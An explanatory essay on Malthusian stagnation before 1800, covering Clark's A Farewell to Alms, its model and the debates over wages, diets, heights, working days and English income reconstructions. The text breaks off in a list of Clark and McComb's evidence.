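# Malthusian Stagnation before 1800 and Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms

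## What is the Malthusian trap, and what did Clark claim about it?

The Malthusian trap is a state in which better technology eventually raises population but not income per person. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, the English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Economic historians have long disagreed about how much of the past the trap describes. Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, took an unusually strong position in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), arguing that it describes all of history up to about 1800.

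Clark's central claim is that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. He argues that income per person, meaning the food, clothing, heat, light and housing available, varied from place to place and century to century but had no upward trend. In 1800, living standards in England and the Netherlands, the rich societies of the day, roughly matched those of the Stone Age, and most people in China and Japan probably lived worse than that. Incomes then rose sharply in some countries, and the richest economies now have incomes ten to twenty times the 1800 average. Plotted over time, income forms a "hockey stick", nearly flat for millennia and then rising steeply.

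The book sold 25,000 hardback copies in less than a year, according to the editors of the *European Review of Economic History*. They published a *Symposium on Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms* (2008), with four invited reviews and a reply from Clark.

The hockey stick combines four separate claims, which people tend to accept or reject together: that incomes before 1800 were low, that they had no upward trend, that population pressure kept them that way, and that the break around 1800 was sudden. Clark did not hold all four equally firmly. In his October 2006 draft of the book, he called the picture of a sudden break unsustainable and thought one could argue for 1600, 1800 or even 1860 as the turning point. He relies most on the claim about population pressure, because he uses its logic to argue that incomes had no trend even in periods that left few records.

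### Three assumptions

Malthus wrote against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who blamed human misery on bad government. He thought the more fundamental cause was the tendency of population to grow whenever people could afford it. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used similar reasoning to conclude that wages must always return to a subsistence level, a doctrine later writers called the iron law of wages. Both men relied on diminishing returns, the principle that when the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

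Clark illustrates this with a peasant who has fifty acres. Working alone, the peasant does best to let cattle or sheep roam and cull them now and then. Two people can keep milk cows. More workers can plough and sow grain, and still more can tend the land as a garden, weeding by hand and manuring carefully. Output per acre rises at each stage while output per person falls. By 1800 an acre could support a family in coastal China or Japan, while England had nearly twenty acres for every farm worker.

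*The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a late draft of Clark's second chapter, starts from a demographic puzzle. A woman can bear twelve or more children, yet the growth of world population from perhaps 100,000 people in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800 works out at an average of only 2.005 surviving children per woman. Something kept the number very close to two. Clark's explanation needs three assumptions:

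1. The birth rate rises with income.
2. The death rate falls as income rises.
3. Income per person falls as population grows.

Suppose a village where births equal deaths acquires a better plough. The population changes slowly, so at first everyone eats better. Better-fed people live longer and have more children, so the population starts to grow. More people now have to work the same fields, and income per person falls until births equal deaths again. By then the village has more people than before, but their income per person is back where it started.

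So the birth and death schedules alone set the long-run income in this model. Technology sets only how many people can live at it.

### Subsistence and starvation

In the Malthusian model, subsistence income is the income per person at which births equal deaths. People living at this level are not necessarily hungry, because it is usually much higher than the biological minimum, the income a person needs to stay alive and able to work.

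Clark gives the example of England, where the population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so income was by definition at subsistence both times. Yet an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650, while two pounds a day, or 2,400 calories, would keep a labourer fit for work. People in a stagnant economy were therefore not necessarily starving. But labourers had less to spare than this, because the wage also had to cover rent, clothes, fuel and days without work. Nine pounds of wheat divided among a family of five with no other earner is less than two pounds each.

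Custom and violence can greatly change subsistence income. Late marriage, lifelong celibacy among women, female infanticide, and an army too weak to keep raiders out all raise it, as DeLong (2022) stresses. By his second edition, Malthus had come to accept that subsistence income differed between countries, according to *The Malthusian Trap*, an introduction on the website LessWrong.

If any income at which population holds steady counts as subsistence, no wage figure on its own can contradict the theory, whether it is nine pounds or eighteen. Researchers can instead test whether births, deaths and wages pushed each other back towards a balance.

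### The algebra

A compact version of the model has two equations. Income per person is

y = A(T/N)^b

where A is the level of technology, T the amount of land, N the population and b the share of income that goes to land. Population grows each year at the rate

f · ln(y/y*)

where y* is subsistence income and f measures how strongly births and deaths respond when income departs from it. For illustration, take b = 0.4 and f = 0.01 a year. Income 10% above subsistence then makes population grow by roughly 0.1% a year. These values are for working the example only, and historians dispute how strong the real response was.

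If A rises once by 10%, income jumps by 10%, and population then grows until y is back at y*. By then N has risen by a factor of 1.1^(1/0.4), or about 27%. The gap between ln y and ln y* closes at the rate b·f, here only 0.4% a year, so half of any gain remains after about 173 years. A village that became 10% richer in 1300 would still be about 5% richer in 1473. Nobody living through those six generations would have noticed a trap, and a historian with two centuries of wage records could easily mistake the gain for a permanent one.

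The result changes if technology improves a little every year instead of once. Let A grow steadily at rate g. Progress keeps pushing income up while population growth keeps pulling it down, and the two forces balance where income equals

y* · exp(g/(b·f))

At that point population grows at g/b a year and income stands still, but it stands still above subsistence. With the same illustrative values:

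| Technological progress per year | Income settles at | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| none | y* | none |
| 0.05% | 1.13 times y* | 0.125% |
| 0.1% | 1.28 times y* | 0.25% |
| 1% | 12 times y* | 2.5% |

Karl Gunnar Persson, an economic historian at the University of Copenhagen, developed a model of this kind with Peter Skott in the mid-1980s, and used it to criticize Clark in *The Malthus delusion* (Persson 2008). The model keeps diminishing returns and the Malthusian response of population to income, but it allows technological progress to be permanent. The classic trap is then a special case, shown in the top row of the table. Persson and Skott wanted a model that fitted Europe after the year 1000, where population kept growing except after shocks such as the Black Death, and incomes differed between countries for centuries. Persson's examples are Italy, where income stayed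 constant above subsistence, and the Netherlands, which slowly grew richer.

Persson's logic is right, and later modellers agree. In VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously*, Madsen and colleagues summarise their own Malthusian model, in which constant technological progress also produces constant population growth and no wage growth. But this result limits the force of Persson's argument against Clark, because steady progress holds income at a higher level without continuing to raise it. For income to keep rising, as Persson believes it did in the Netherlands, progress has to accelerate or something else has to change.

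Clark could reasonably reply that the effect is small. He calls the rate of technological advance "the crucial factor" and puts the typical rate before 1800 at well below 0.05% a year, about a thirtieth of the modern rate. At that rate, the table gives an income premium of at most 13%, which would be hard to see in medieval records. Persson accepts that progress was slow and disputes only that it was sporadic. On these numbers, the two positions imply nearly the same income, though halving f would double the exponent and raise the maximum premium from 13% to 28%.

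The weak point in Clark's reply is that he infers the 0.05% rate of technological improvement from population growth, an inference that works only if income had no trend. England's population grew from about 5.8 million around 1300 to 8.7 million around 1800, or 0.08% a year. Multiplying by b shows that technology needed to improve by only 0.03% a year to keep incomes level. If incomes were rising, technology must have been improving faster by exactly the rate of income growth. So the low figure is not independent evidence that incomes were flat.

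The bottom row shows why slow technology is essential to Clark's story. Even a fully Malthusian population could not have absorbed progress of 1% a year without first becoming about twelve times richer. (The rich countries of today did not get there by this route. Their birth rates fell, where the model would have them growing by 2.5% a year.)

Another modification more seriously challenges the idea that better technology only increased the population. Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf (2010) split the economy into farming and industry and assumed that parents trade off children against other things they could buy. In their model, better farming still leaves subsistence income unchanged, but better industry raises it permanently, because households buy more manufactured goods and have fewer children when those goods become cheaper. Their test on pre-industrial English data supports this, which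 suggests that the kind of technological progress matters as well as its speed.

### Why Clark counted plague as a blessing

If births and deaths alone determine long-run income, anything that kills more people at a given income must raise long-run income. The population shrinks, each survivor has more land, and income settles at a higher y*. Clark wrote that in the Malthusian economy "vice now was virtue then, and virtue vice". He called war, disorder, harvest failures and bad sanitation "the friends of mankind", and argued that peace, public health and transfers to the poor made people poorer. He attributes high incomes in eighteenth-century England and the Netherlands partly to filth, noting that Londoners lived above cesspits in their own basements, and attributes Japanese poverty partly to cleanliness.

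By the same reasoning, bad government does no harm to living standards in the long run. If a king takes a tenth of everyone's income and wastes it on palaces, after-tax income drops below subsistence and deaths exceed births. Population then falls until those who remain earn enough to pay the tax and live as before. With b at 0.4, it has to fall by about 23%. Clark even lists inequality among the virtues. Rents spread evenly over the population would only support more people, whereas an aristocracy can enjoy them while leaving labourers little worse off, so average income could rise while the typical person gained nothing. As Persson complained, this makes the headline claim about "the average person" somewhat loose.

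The economist Bryan Caplan thought Clark had misread his own model. In *Malthus on Stilts* he argued that a harvest failure lowers the income that a given number of people can produce, and that people die because they are poorer, not because the death rate at a given income has risen. In the algebra, A falls and y* does not change, so the survivors' income eventually returns to its old level but rises no higher. Caplan added that plague and war also leave the survivors weaker and less productive.

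Clark answered in *Clark Replies* with the example of the Black Death. England's population fell from 4.9 million in 1348 to 3.4 million by 1350, yet the harvest of 1349 came in and wheat got cheaper. The price of an ox halved and real wages doubled. He argued that the plague killed people but left the economy intact. Even if a disease does damage production, income still ends up higher provided the disease also raises the death rate at each level of income, because lower productivity affects only the size of the population.

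Clark therefore has the stronger case on disease, and Caplan (2007), in *Reply to Clark*, deferred to him on the plague. But the wage figure is weaker evidence than it seems. With b at 0.4, the loss of nearly a third of the population should raise income by about 16%, far less than double. Either returns to labour diminished much more steeply than that, or labourers gained at the expense of landlords. Persson suspects that wage swings of this kind partly reflect workers' bargaining power. The plague also did not enrich everyone. Rodríguez-Caballero (2022) describes a long decline in average income after the Black Death in Europe's frontier economies, where land was already plentiful and having fewer people brought no relief.

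Caplan has the stronger argument about harvests. In *Arnold on Clark*, a further post in the exchange, he granted that a single famine leaves the survivors temporarily better off once normal harvests return. Clark went further. He asked readers to compare two economies with the same average food supply, one steady and the other losing a tenth of its people to a bad harvest every twenty years. He thought people in the second would be better off on average, since famine would cause some of the deaths that poverty would otherwise cause. This requires an assumption beyond his three, that a bad year kills more people than an equally good year saves. If the response is the same size in both directions, as in the equations above, population can hold steady only when ln y averages ln y*, and famines bring no gain. An uneven response is plausible, since a good harvest cannot bring back people who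 have already starved, but Clark's case for counting public granaries among the vices depends on this added assumption.

In *Clark's intellectual Sudoku*, Hans-Joachim Voth (2008), an economic historian then at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, agreed that high mortality held up European wages, but objected that few people would say more death increases well-being. Clark had a partial defence, since his list of virtues and vices counts only material income per person, but he lost it by calling the plague a blessing. He argued that 1.5 million people died prematurely in 1349, but six generations then lived very well, and a further 1.5 million later enjoyed longer lives as the plague receded. Caplan asked why a smaller population over six generations should count for nothing, and why, if killing a quarter of the people is a gift, killing half or nine-tenths would not be a better one. Clark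 conceded that population size may also have value, but replied that in practice people give it very little weight.

How much the extra income shortened lives depends on how births respond to income, an assumption Clark changed between drafts. In a stable population, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the birth rate, so 33 births per thousand people a year means a life expectancy of about thirty years. The October 2006 draft assumed that births did not depend on income, so higher death rates at each income level raise income but leave life expectancy unchanged. In the later version, births rise with income, so the richer, dirtier society has more births and, to stay in balance, more deaths. If births go from 33 to 36 per thousand, life expectancy drops from thirty years to about twenty-eight. Voth's objection therefore applies more strongly to the later version, in which the higher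 incomes of the English came with shorter lives.

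## Did people in 1800 live no better than their distant ancestors?

The Malthusian model predicts that income had no upward trend, and testing this prediction requires evidence from many societies over thousands of years. In the October 2006 draft of his book, Clark assembled evidence on wages measured in grain, food eaten, body height and hours of work.

### Wages in wheat

Wages allow the most direct comparison, though only for societies that had paid labourers and left records of prices. Clark divided an unskilled labourer's daily wage by the price of wheat. The draft includes these results:

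| Place and date | Day wage in pounds of wheat |
|---|---|
| Old Babylonia, 1800–1600 BC | 15 |
| Assyria, 1500–1350 BC | 10 |
| Neo-Babylonia, 900–400 BC | 9 |
| Athens, 408 BC | 30 |
| Athens, 328 BC | 24 |
| Roman Egypt, about AD 250 | 8 |
| Amsterdam, 1780–1800 | 21 |
| Istanbul, 1780–1800 | 18 |
| England, 1780–1800 | 13 |
| Milan, 1780–1800 | 5.6 |
| Kyoto, 1791–1800 | 4.5 |

An English labourer in the 1790s earned slightly less grain than a Babylonian farm worker more than 3,000 years earlier. Among societies of the same period, better technology did not bring higher wages either, since labourers in Istanbul earned more wheat than those in England.

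The median of the six ancient wages is 12.5 pounds, against 11 pounds for all seventeen late eighteenth-century wages in the draft. Without Athens, which seems to have been unusual, the ancient median falls to 9.5 pounds. Walter Scheidel, an ancient historian at Stanford, surveyed wheat wages from 1800 BC to AD 1300 in *Real Wages in Early Economies* (2010) and found that, with a few exceptions, unskilled labourers earned very little. But his *Real wages in Roman Egypt* (2008) supports Clark on the lack of a trend, because it found that labourers there could buy about as much as those in parts of Europe and Asia in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

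Wages measured in wheat are a crude guide to living standards. Clark notes that they overstate living standards in Poland, where grain was cheap because the country exported it. If cloth or iron pots become cheaper while wheat does not, labourers are better off but their wheat wage stays the same. English labourers around 1800 spent only 44% of their budgets on grain and other starches, so the measure misses price changes in more than half of what they bought.

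### Food

Foragers earned no wages, so Clark compared diets. English farm labourers' families ate about 1,500 kilocalories per person a day in 1787–96. The median for twelve modern groups of foragers and simple farmers is 2,340, ranging from 1,452 among the Yanomamo of Brazil to 3,827 among the Ache of Paraguay. The English families also ate 28 grams of protein per person a day, about half as much as the few groups for which Clark had protein figures.

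However, the English number comes from surveys of poorer families during a debate about the cost of poor relief. Most were farm labourers, who made up about 40% of the population. The number is also suspiciously low. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, Clark gives 1,500 kilocalories as the biological minimum. Children need less than adults, which lowers a family average, but the men in these families did heavy work about 300 days a year. The surveys may have missed some food, such as the generous meals farmers provided at harvest.

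The families' purchases also suggest that they were not starving. They spent only 61% of their food budget on cereals and pulses, compared with 83% for Indian farm labourers in 1950 and 95% in Japan around 1750. The rest went mostly on meat, dairy products and sugar, and as Clark himself wrote, "Very poor people do not buy such goods." The surveys are decent evidence that poor English families ate no more than foragers, but they do not show that the English in general ate less.

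### Height

Height reflects nutrition and illness in childhood, and archaeologists can estimate it from bones. Clark estimated that men around 1800 averaged about 167 cm in Europe, 162 cm in Asia and 164 cm worldwide. The median for modern foraging and subsistence groups is 165 cm.

Skeletons are better evidence because they come from people who lived in the distant past. Clark found no trend in height in 9,477 sets of remains from Europe between AD 1 and 1800. Men in collections from before AD 1 average 168 cm, which he describes as taller than men in eighteenth-century England and the Netherlands. His own table supports this for Holland, at 167 cm, but not for London, at 170 cm. Many of the collections are small, such as 42 skeletons from Lerna in Greece, and Clark warns of large errors in estimating a population's height from them. The skeletons make a large improvement before 1800 unlikely,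 but the height estimates are too imprecise to establish a decline.

Clark's own theory also makes height a doubtful guide to income. He thinks disease kept English and Dutch incomes high, but disease also stunts children, so a dirty, crowded society could be richer than a healthy one and still have shorter people.

### Work, and the trouble with modern foragers

Men in thirteen modern foraging and simple farming societies worked a median of 5.9 hours a day, averaged over the whole year and including food preparation and child care. English farm labourers around 1800 did 8.2 hours of paid work a day, and building workers did 9, not counting unpaid work.

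In the Malthusian model, this extra effort need not have made anyone richer. If everyone in a village goes from working 2,100 hours a year to 3,200, the population eventually grows enough to absorb the extra output, and people work 3,200 hours for the same annual income as before. Clark concluded that religious bans on work on Sundays and holy days made people better off. If he is right about hours, and incomes in 1800 were the same as in the Stone Age, then life had become worse.

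The figures for work are not fully comparable. Those for the Yanomamo and three other groups count only time spent on food. More importantly, most of the thirteen societies farmed. The three that lived purely by hunting and gathering were the Ache (6.9 hours), the !Kung of Botswana (6.4) and the Hiwi of Venezuela (3.0).

The mixing of foragers and farmers matters even more in Clark's comparison of food produced per hour of work. He estimated 2,600 kilocalories for English farming in 1800 and a median of over 4,500 for what he calls foragers. But the high figures come from people who burned patches of forest and planted crops. The highest, 110,000 kilocalories an hour, is for maize grown by the Mikea of Madagascar, and maize reached Madagascar only after Europeans had brought it from the Americas. The five entries for actual hunting and gathering have a median of 1,770, well below the English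 figure.

Even true modern foragers are uncertain stand-ins for ancient ones. Farmers have taken most of the best land, so the foragers who remain may live worse than their predecessors did. But many have metal tools and can trade with their neighbours, which may make them better off. There is no obvious way to tell which bias is larger.

Even some of Clark's critics share his low opinion of early farming. George Grantham, who rejected the Malthusian account of industrialization in his review for the 2008 symposium, accepted that the spread of farming did not raise income per person significantly above its level under hunting and gathering, and may have lowered it. Critics disagree with Clark more sharply about what happened afterwards in the richer farming societies.

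### Chairs, clocks and tea

Voth thought Clark's claim about England "must be wrong", because even the English poor owned things that no forager had. He cited eighteenth-century Essex inventories of the belongings of elderly paupers, who left their possessions to the parish in return for support. Of these households, 95% owned chairs, 49% candlesticks, 46% items for making tea, 27% a looking-glass and 20% a clock or watch. Farm labourers in the 1790s still bought tea, sugar and alcohol despite hardship from bad harvests. Voth argued that measures of real wages leave out the value people place on variety, so the apparent stagnation is partly a measurement error.

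The inventories have their own bias toward people who had possessions to leave, and the elderly had spent a lifetime collecting theirs. A family that moves camp every few weeks also has little use for a chair, however rich it is. Clocks and mirrors are harder to explain away, because a forager could not have obtained either, however hard they worked.

Clark conceded in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* that new goods make comparison "tricky", but replied that people before 1800 consumed mostly food, shelter and clothing. His budget for English labourers supports this, since 91% of their spending went on these goods. But a good can be worth far more to people than they spend on it. A pauper might have given up far more than the price of a few candles to avoid sitting in the dark. The variety of people's diets, at least, supports Clark's view, since English labourers ate mainly bread while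 the Yanomamo ate monkey, tapir, fish, caterpillars, palm fruits and honey, among much else.

DeLong, in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, takes a position between the two. He thinks living standards were close to flat for necessities from 3000 BC until almost 1900, but not for luxuries or culture. This view fits both the evidence on food and height and the Essex inventories, but it means giving up the claim that nothing in material life improved.

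### Average income and the growth of towns

Persson objected that wages are a poor guide to average income, which also includes rents and profits. He used estimates of income per person in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for differences in prices. Bare survival costs about $355 a year in these units, and he used $400 as a more practical floor. Even the most conservative estimate for the Roman Empire is more than twice that floor, and the optimistic ones are four to five times as high. The estimate for England in 1688 is about $1,400.

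These estimates show that average incomes before 1800 could be well above survival level, and Clark agrees. He calculated that an English building labourer's daily wage in 1800 bought 2.5 times as much food as a construction labourer's in Malawi in 2001–2. Persson's numbers don't settle whether incomes rose over time. England in 1688 was 75% richer than Rome if Roman income was about $800, but poorer if it was $1,700, the highest estimate he mentions.

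His argument from towns does not depend on these estimates. Townspeople grow little food, so when their share of the population rises, each farmer has to feed more people. Persson imagined an economy in which:

- the share of people in towns rises from 5% to 20%;
- the average townsperson, counting the elite, goes from earning twice as much as a country person to four times as much;
- people eat 0.4% more food for each 1% rise in their income.

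His formula implies that output per farm worker must then more than triple, or rise by a factor of 2.2 if imports equal a tenth of food production. He thought these numbers plausible for many parts of Europe after the eleventh century and concluded that average income could not have stayed constant.

The tripling looks too large. At first, 95 country people feed every 100 people, and later 80 do, so each feeds 19% more people. Townspeople also eat more as they grow richer. In a simple calculation that balances food grown against food eaten, using Persson's numbers and no imports, output per farm worker must rise by about 34% if country incomes stay the same, and by about 63% if they rise in step with output.

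Yet Persson's conclusion about average income still holds with the smaller figure. If country people gain nothing while the towns grow and become richer as he assumed, average income still rises by 52%. Most of this rise comes from his assumption that the income gap between town and country widened. If townspeople had continued to earn only twice as much as country people, average income would have risen by 14%.

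Clark can accept such gains, since he allowed that inequality could raise average income. He put the limit at a doubling, because rents and returns on capital made up perhaps half of all income in farming societies. The world average could also have stayed flat while Europe grew, if incomes fell elsewhere.

The economist Robert Allen compared labourers' earnings in different cities with the cost of a survival basket, the bare minimum of food, clothing and other goods a person needs. According to a summary of his work by The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology and industry, labourers in eighteenth-century London and Amsterdam earned about four times the cost of the basket, while those in Vienna, Delhi and Beijing earned only a little more than it cost. The choice of yardstick matters a great deal, since London wages were only 1.6 times Viennese wages when measured in wheat.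 Differences this large between cities make it hard to picture an "average person in 1800". They are consistent with the Malthusian model, which allows subsistence income to vary between societies, but they weaken Clark's generalization that people before 1800 lived comfortably above the biological minimum. In *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms* (2008), Allen judged the evidence questionable for this claim and for five of the book's other main claims.

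Clark defended his interpretation in his 2008 reply to the symposium, *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history*, which lists seven major criticisms, including Persson's and Voth's view that world incomes rose between the Stone Age and 1800. According to the blog unevenandcombinedthoughts, Clark's 2022 discussion paper claims that a range of measures proves him right. The blogger was not fully convinced but acknowledged that he could be.

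### A test across countries

If the Malthusian model is right, societies with better technology or better land should have had more people, but not richer ones. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

They used the number of years since most people within a country's modern borders had taken up farming as a proxy for technology. A direct comparison of technology with population could mislead, because a large population may itself produce more inventions. The population in 1500, however, could not have affected when people took up farming thousands of years earlier. Societies that farmed early could support specialists, who developed writing, metalworking and other technologies. Countries that had farmed for longer did have more advanced communications, transport and industry in both the year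 1 and the year 1000.

Some hidden cause might still explain both early farming and dense population. To check, Ashraf and Galor also predicted when farming began in each region from the number of wild plant and animal species there that people could domesticate. The estimated effect of earlier farming on population density became even stronger. They had too few countries with income data to repeat this check for income.

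They measured land quality by combining the percentage of arable land with an index of soil and temperature. These are modern measurements, so the method assumes that large differences between countries have changed little in 2,000 years.

The table gives the percentage change associated with a 1% longer history of farming, with standard errors in brackets:

| Year | Countries | Population density | Income per person |
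|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 (0.59) | 0.16 (0.14) |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 (0.36) | 0.07 (0.05) |
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 (0.48) | 0.11 (0.07) |

The effects on population density are statistically significant and eight to eleven times as large as the effects on income, which are not significant. The pattern is the same for land quality. In 1500, land that was 1% better was associated with 0.58% more people per square kilometre and only 0.04% more income.

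This is good evidence that better technology mainly raised population, but it does not show that income was unaffected. The estimate for 1500 is compatible with an effect on income of anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. At the top of that range, a country with twice as long a history of farming would have been about a third richer. When Ashraf and Galor replaced the farming dates with a direct index of technology, the estimated effect on income in the year 1 was 0.68, with a standard error of 0.43. With so few countries, the test could easily miss a moderate gain.

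The income data are weaker still. Of the 31 countries in the 1500 sample, 16 are European and only 2 are African. All the figures come from the economist Angus Maddison, and several countries share identical values. Ashraf and Galor worried that he might have filled gaps by assuming that pre-industrial incomes were similar, which would make the test circular. He denied it, and they found enough variation in his numbers to believe him. When they gave less weight to countries with identical incomes, two effects became weakly significant for the year 1000. Countries with a longer history of farming had slightly higher incomes, and countries with better land had slightly lower ones.

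Clark distrusts the same data for the opposite reason. Maddison estimates that income in western Europe rose from $450 in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820, but Clark thinks Maddison assumed that better technology must have improved people's lives. Persson accused Clark of dismissing the estimates because they contradicted his theory. If Clark is right to reject them, though, he cannot also rely on Ashraf and Galor's finding about income.

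Their method also compares countries at the same date, so it would not detect a rise in income that all of them shared. The comparisons end in 1500, long before paupers in Essex had tea and clocks.

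## Was England already growing richer before 1800?

England is the best place to look for a rise in incomes, because historians can follow its wages and prices back to 1209. Two groups have reconstructed incomes from English records, but they disagree about whether people in the late Middle Ages were much poorer than people in 1800 or about as well off.

### Two reconstructions

Clark adds up what people received, starting with the day wages of builders and farm workers, adjusted for prices, and then adding rents from land and houses and the returns on other property. In *Before the Dawn* (2021), Clark and the independent researcher Maximilian McComb report that real wages were higher than in 1800 in about half the decades between the 1200s and the 1790s. Wages rose and fell as the population changed but had no lasting upward trend.

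In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell, Alexander Klein, Mark Overton and Bas van Leeuwen instead added up what the economy produced and divided the total by population. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) describes the method. For crops, the team multiplied the area sown by the yield per acre, and for livestock, the number of animals by the output of each. They estimated industry from records such as wool exports, blast furnaces and duties on tin, and services from trade, shipping and government revenue.

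Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018) report in *Clark's Malthus delusion* that, by this method, GDP per person grew by 0.17% a year from 1270 to 1700 and by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. The first rate is slow, but it doubles income per person over 430 years.

Income per person stagnated until 1348, jumped after the Black Death, stayed roughly level from about 1400 to 1650, and then rose again. Malthus would have predicted the jump, since the survivors had more land each. The plateau challenges Clark's argument, because the recovery in population that began in the late fifteenth century should have pushed income back down, and in this series it did not.

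Both reconstructions involve much guesswork. To estimate national income, Clark assumes that 60% of people worked in farming before 1680. Broadberry acknowledges in *The Size of the Medieval Economy* (2024) that his team's medieval farm figures come mostly from lords' estates, which held at most 25–30% of farmland. The team had no farm accounts for 1492–1553, so they inferred output for those years from prices and wages. They also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population.

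### How many days did people work?

Much of the gap between the two reconstructions comes from different assumptions about the length of the working year. Clark assumes men worked about 300 days a year throughout. Broadberry's team thinks the working year may have been as short as 165 days after the Black Death, rising to more than 300 during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate a larger increase, from about 100 days in 1360 to nearly 350 by 1850.

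The choice can reverse the result. In Clark and McComb's figures, a farm labourer's day wage bought 53% more in 1450–99 than in 1834. The table shows what this implies for annual pay if labourers in 1834 worked 300 days:

| Days worked in 1450–99 | Annual pay in 1450–99 (1834 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 153 |
| 250 | 127 |
| 200 | 102 |
| 165 | 84 |
| 100 | 51 |

The same wage records can therefore make the fifteenth-century labourer 50% richer than the labourer of 1834, or only half as rich. The two are equally rich at 196 working days a year.

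Several direct estimates suggest that the working year got longer. Broadberry and colleagues cite estimates of 165 days for 1433, about 260 for the late sixteenth century, and, from Voth, 258 for 1760 and 333 for 1830. Clark's own earlier research with Ysbrand van der Werf found 257 days in 1560–99 and 312 by 1685. The estimates differ on when the increase happened, but none supports a constant 300 days.

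Humphries and Weisdorf's figure of 100 days is less direct. They divided the annual pay of workers hired by the year by the going day wage, and took the result as the number of days a day labourer worked in a year. This assumes that both kinds of worker earned about the same over a year. Clark and McComb point to records that conflict with this estimate. Craftsmen at York Minster averaged 149 shillings a year in 1415, which at the usual sixpence a day comes to nearly 300 days. In 1408 the king paid carpenters at Windsor 5.4 pence a day for all 365 days. If they had worked only 100 days, they would have earned about 20 pence for each, more than three times the normal rate. These were skilled men working for wealthy employers, though, so they may not represent ordinary labourers.

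Even if Broadberry's team is right about the working year, growth from working longer is different from growth from better technology. People who work twice as many days for the same day wage have more to spend, but much less free time. Broadberry attributes about half of the growth in income per person in most periods to rising productivity, and nearly all of it between the 1690s and the 1830s.

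### The quarrel over ploughed land

Clark (2017), in *Growth or stagnation?*, challenged the output estimates with four tests. He asked whether medieval farms, on these estimates, could have employed everyone at harvest, whether they produced enough to cover their workers' wages, whether ploughed land and pasture gave plausible relative returns, and whether a much shorter working year was possible. He concluded that farm output must have grown far less than the fourfold increase in the book by Broadberry's team, because medieval farms produced more than the team thought.

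That would require more ploughed land. Broadberry's team puts the ploughed area in 1290 at 12.75 million acres, while Clark argues for at least 18 million. His figure is 56% of England's surface, and over 4 million acres more than farmers ploughed in 1871, when they had better drainage and many more people to feed. Broadberry and colleagues calculated that farmers would have needed another 330,000 working animals to plough the extra land, which would also have taken pasture from the sheep that produced England's main export. They also worked backwards from the official figure of 13.83 million acres for 1871. They subtracted 3.2 million acres that farmers had gained by draining marshes, clearing woods and improving poor soils, and added back 2.1 million lost to pasture, towns and parks, to get 12.73 million.

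Many of these adjustments are rough, but Clark would be right only if the errors came to more than 5 million acres, so his critics clearly have the better case on land. His farm output series also grows too slowly in the eighteenth century, by only about 4% while population grows by about 70%. England did not yet import much food, so this would mean that food per person fell by nearly 40%. Clark and McComb's own data show no such fall. The food that employers gave farm labourers was worth slightly more in 1793–96 than in 1650–99, after adjusting for prices.

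The harvest test is harder to settle. Clark found that harvest work took an average of 29 days per man in 1770–1861, but that the medieval output estimates imply too little work to keep men busy at harvest, even though employers paid extra then. His critics replied that he had counted all male farm workers as crop workers, although livestock made up 42–64% of farm output. Dividing the workers between crops and livestock in proportion to output raises the medieval figure to about 30 days or more. But shepherds and dairymen could have helped with the harvest, and Clark and McComb note that many women did. Full employment at harvest is also weak evidence of how much men worked during the rest of the year. Clark estimated 3 to 3.5 days of other work for each harvest day, and his critics pointed out that this adds up to only 116–131 days a year.

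### What a day's food cost

Clark and McComb found a cleverer way to test how long the working year was. Medieval employers sometimes fed their workers and paid them less in cash. If a carpenter earned fourpence a day without food and two and a half pence with it, the food cost about 38% of the full wage.

A labourer who worked only 100 days a year had to make each day's pay last 3.65 days. A day's food could then cost at most 27% of a day's wage, even if the labourer bought nothing else. In 1834, when people worked at least 300 days a year, a day's food cost 40% of a day's wage. Clark and McComb scaled this down to a year of 100–150 days and expected food to cost 15–20% of the medieval day's wage. In the records for 1350–1602, it averaged 41%.

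That figure averages five periods equally. Weighting them by the number of records gives a similar figure, 39%. However, 152 of the 182 records come from the fifteenth century and only 8 from 1350–99, when the working year was supposedly shortest. Employers may also have served better meals than labourers ate at home, particularly after a law of 1351 capped cash wages.

A more basic objection is that many labourers had some land of their own. They could have worked for wages on 100 days and grown food on many of the others. But their income would then have been higher than 100 days' wages, so they were not as poor as the shortest estimates of the working year imply. The test is strong evidence that medieval labourers did not live on 100 days' wages alone, but weaker evidence about exactly how many days they worked.

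Farm accounts suggest a working year between Humphries and Weisdorf's estimate and 300 days. Using Humphries and Weisdorf's working year and the output estimates from Broadberry's team, Clark and McComb calculated that labour would have received only 21% of farm output in 1270–1450, about half its nineteenth-century share. After rent, tithes and the cost of capital, 27% of output would have gone to nobody, which is impossible. Broadberry and colleagues found that with a 300-day year, wages would have exceeded the whole value of farm output in the 1450s. Clark and McComb estimate that labourers worked at least 200–250 days. At 200 days, labourers in 1450–99 would have been about as well off as in 1834, and with a much shorter year they would have been poorer.

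Clark and McComb's other evidence is mixed:

- **Houses.** Surviving medieval farmhouses suggest 12–14 square metres of floor space per person, about twice what modern countries with the incomes estimated by Broadberry's team would have. Better houses are more likely to survive, but some villages still have ten to thirty of them, and many belonged to families with modest holdings.
- **Food sellers.** Exeter had 9 sellers of meat and fish per thousand people in 1377, but only about 4 in 1850. This is only a rough guide to diet, because a seller in 1850 may have served many more customers.
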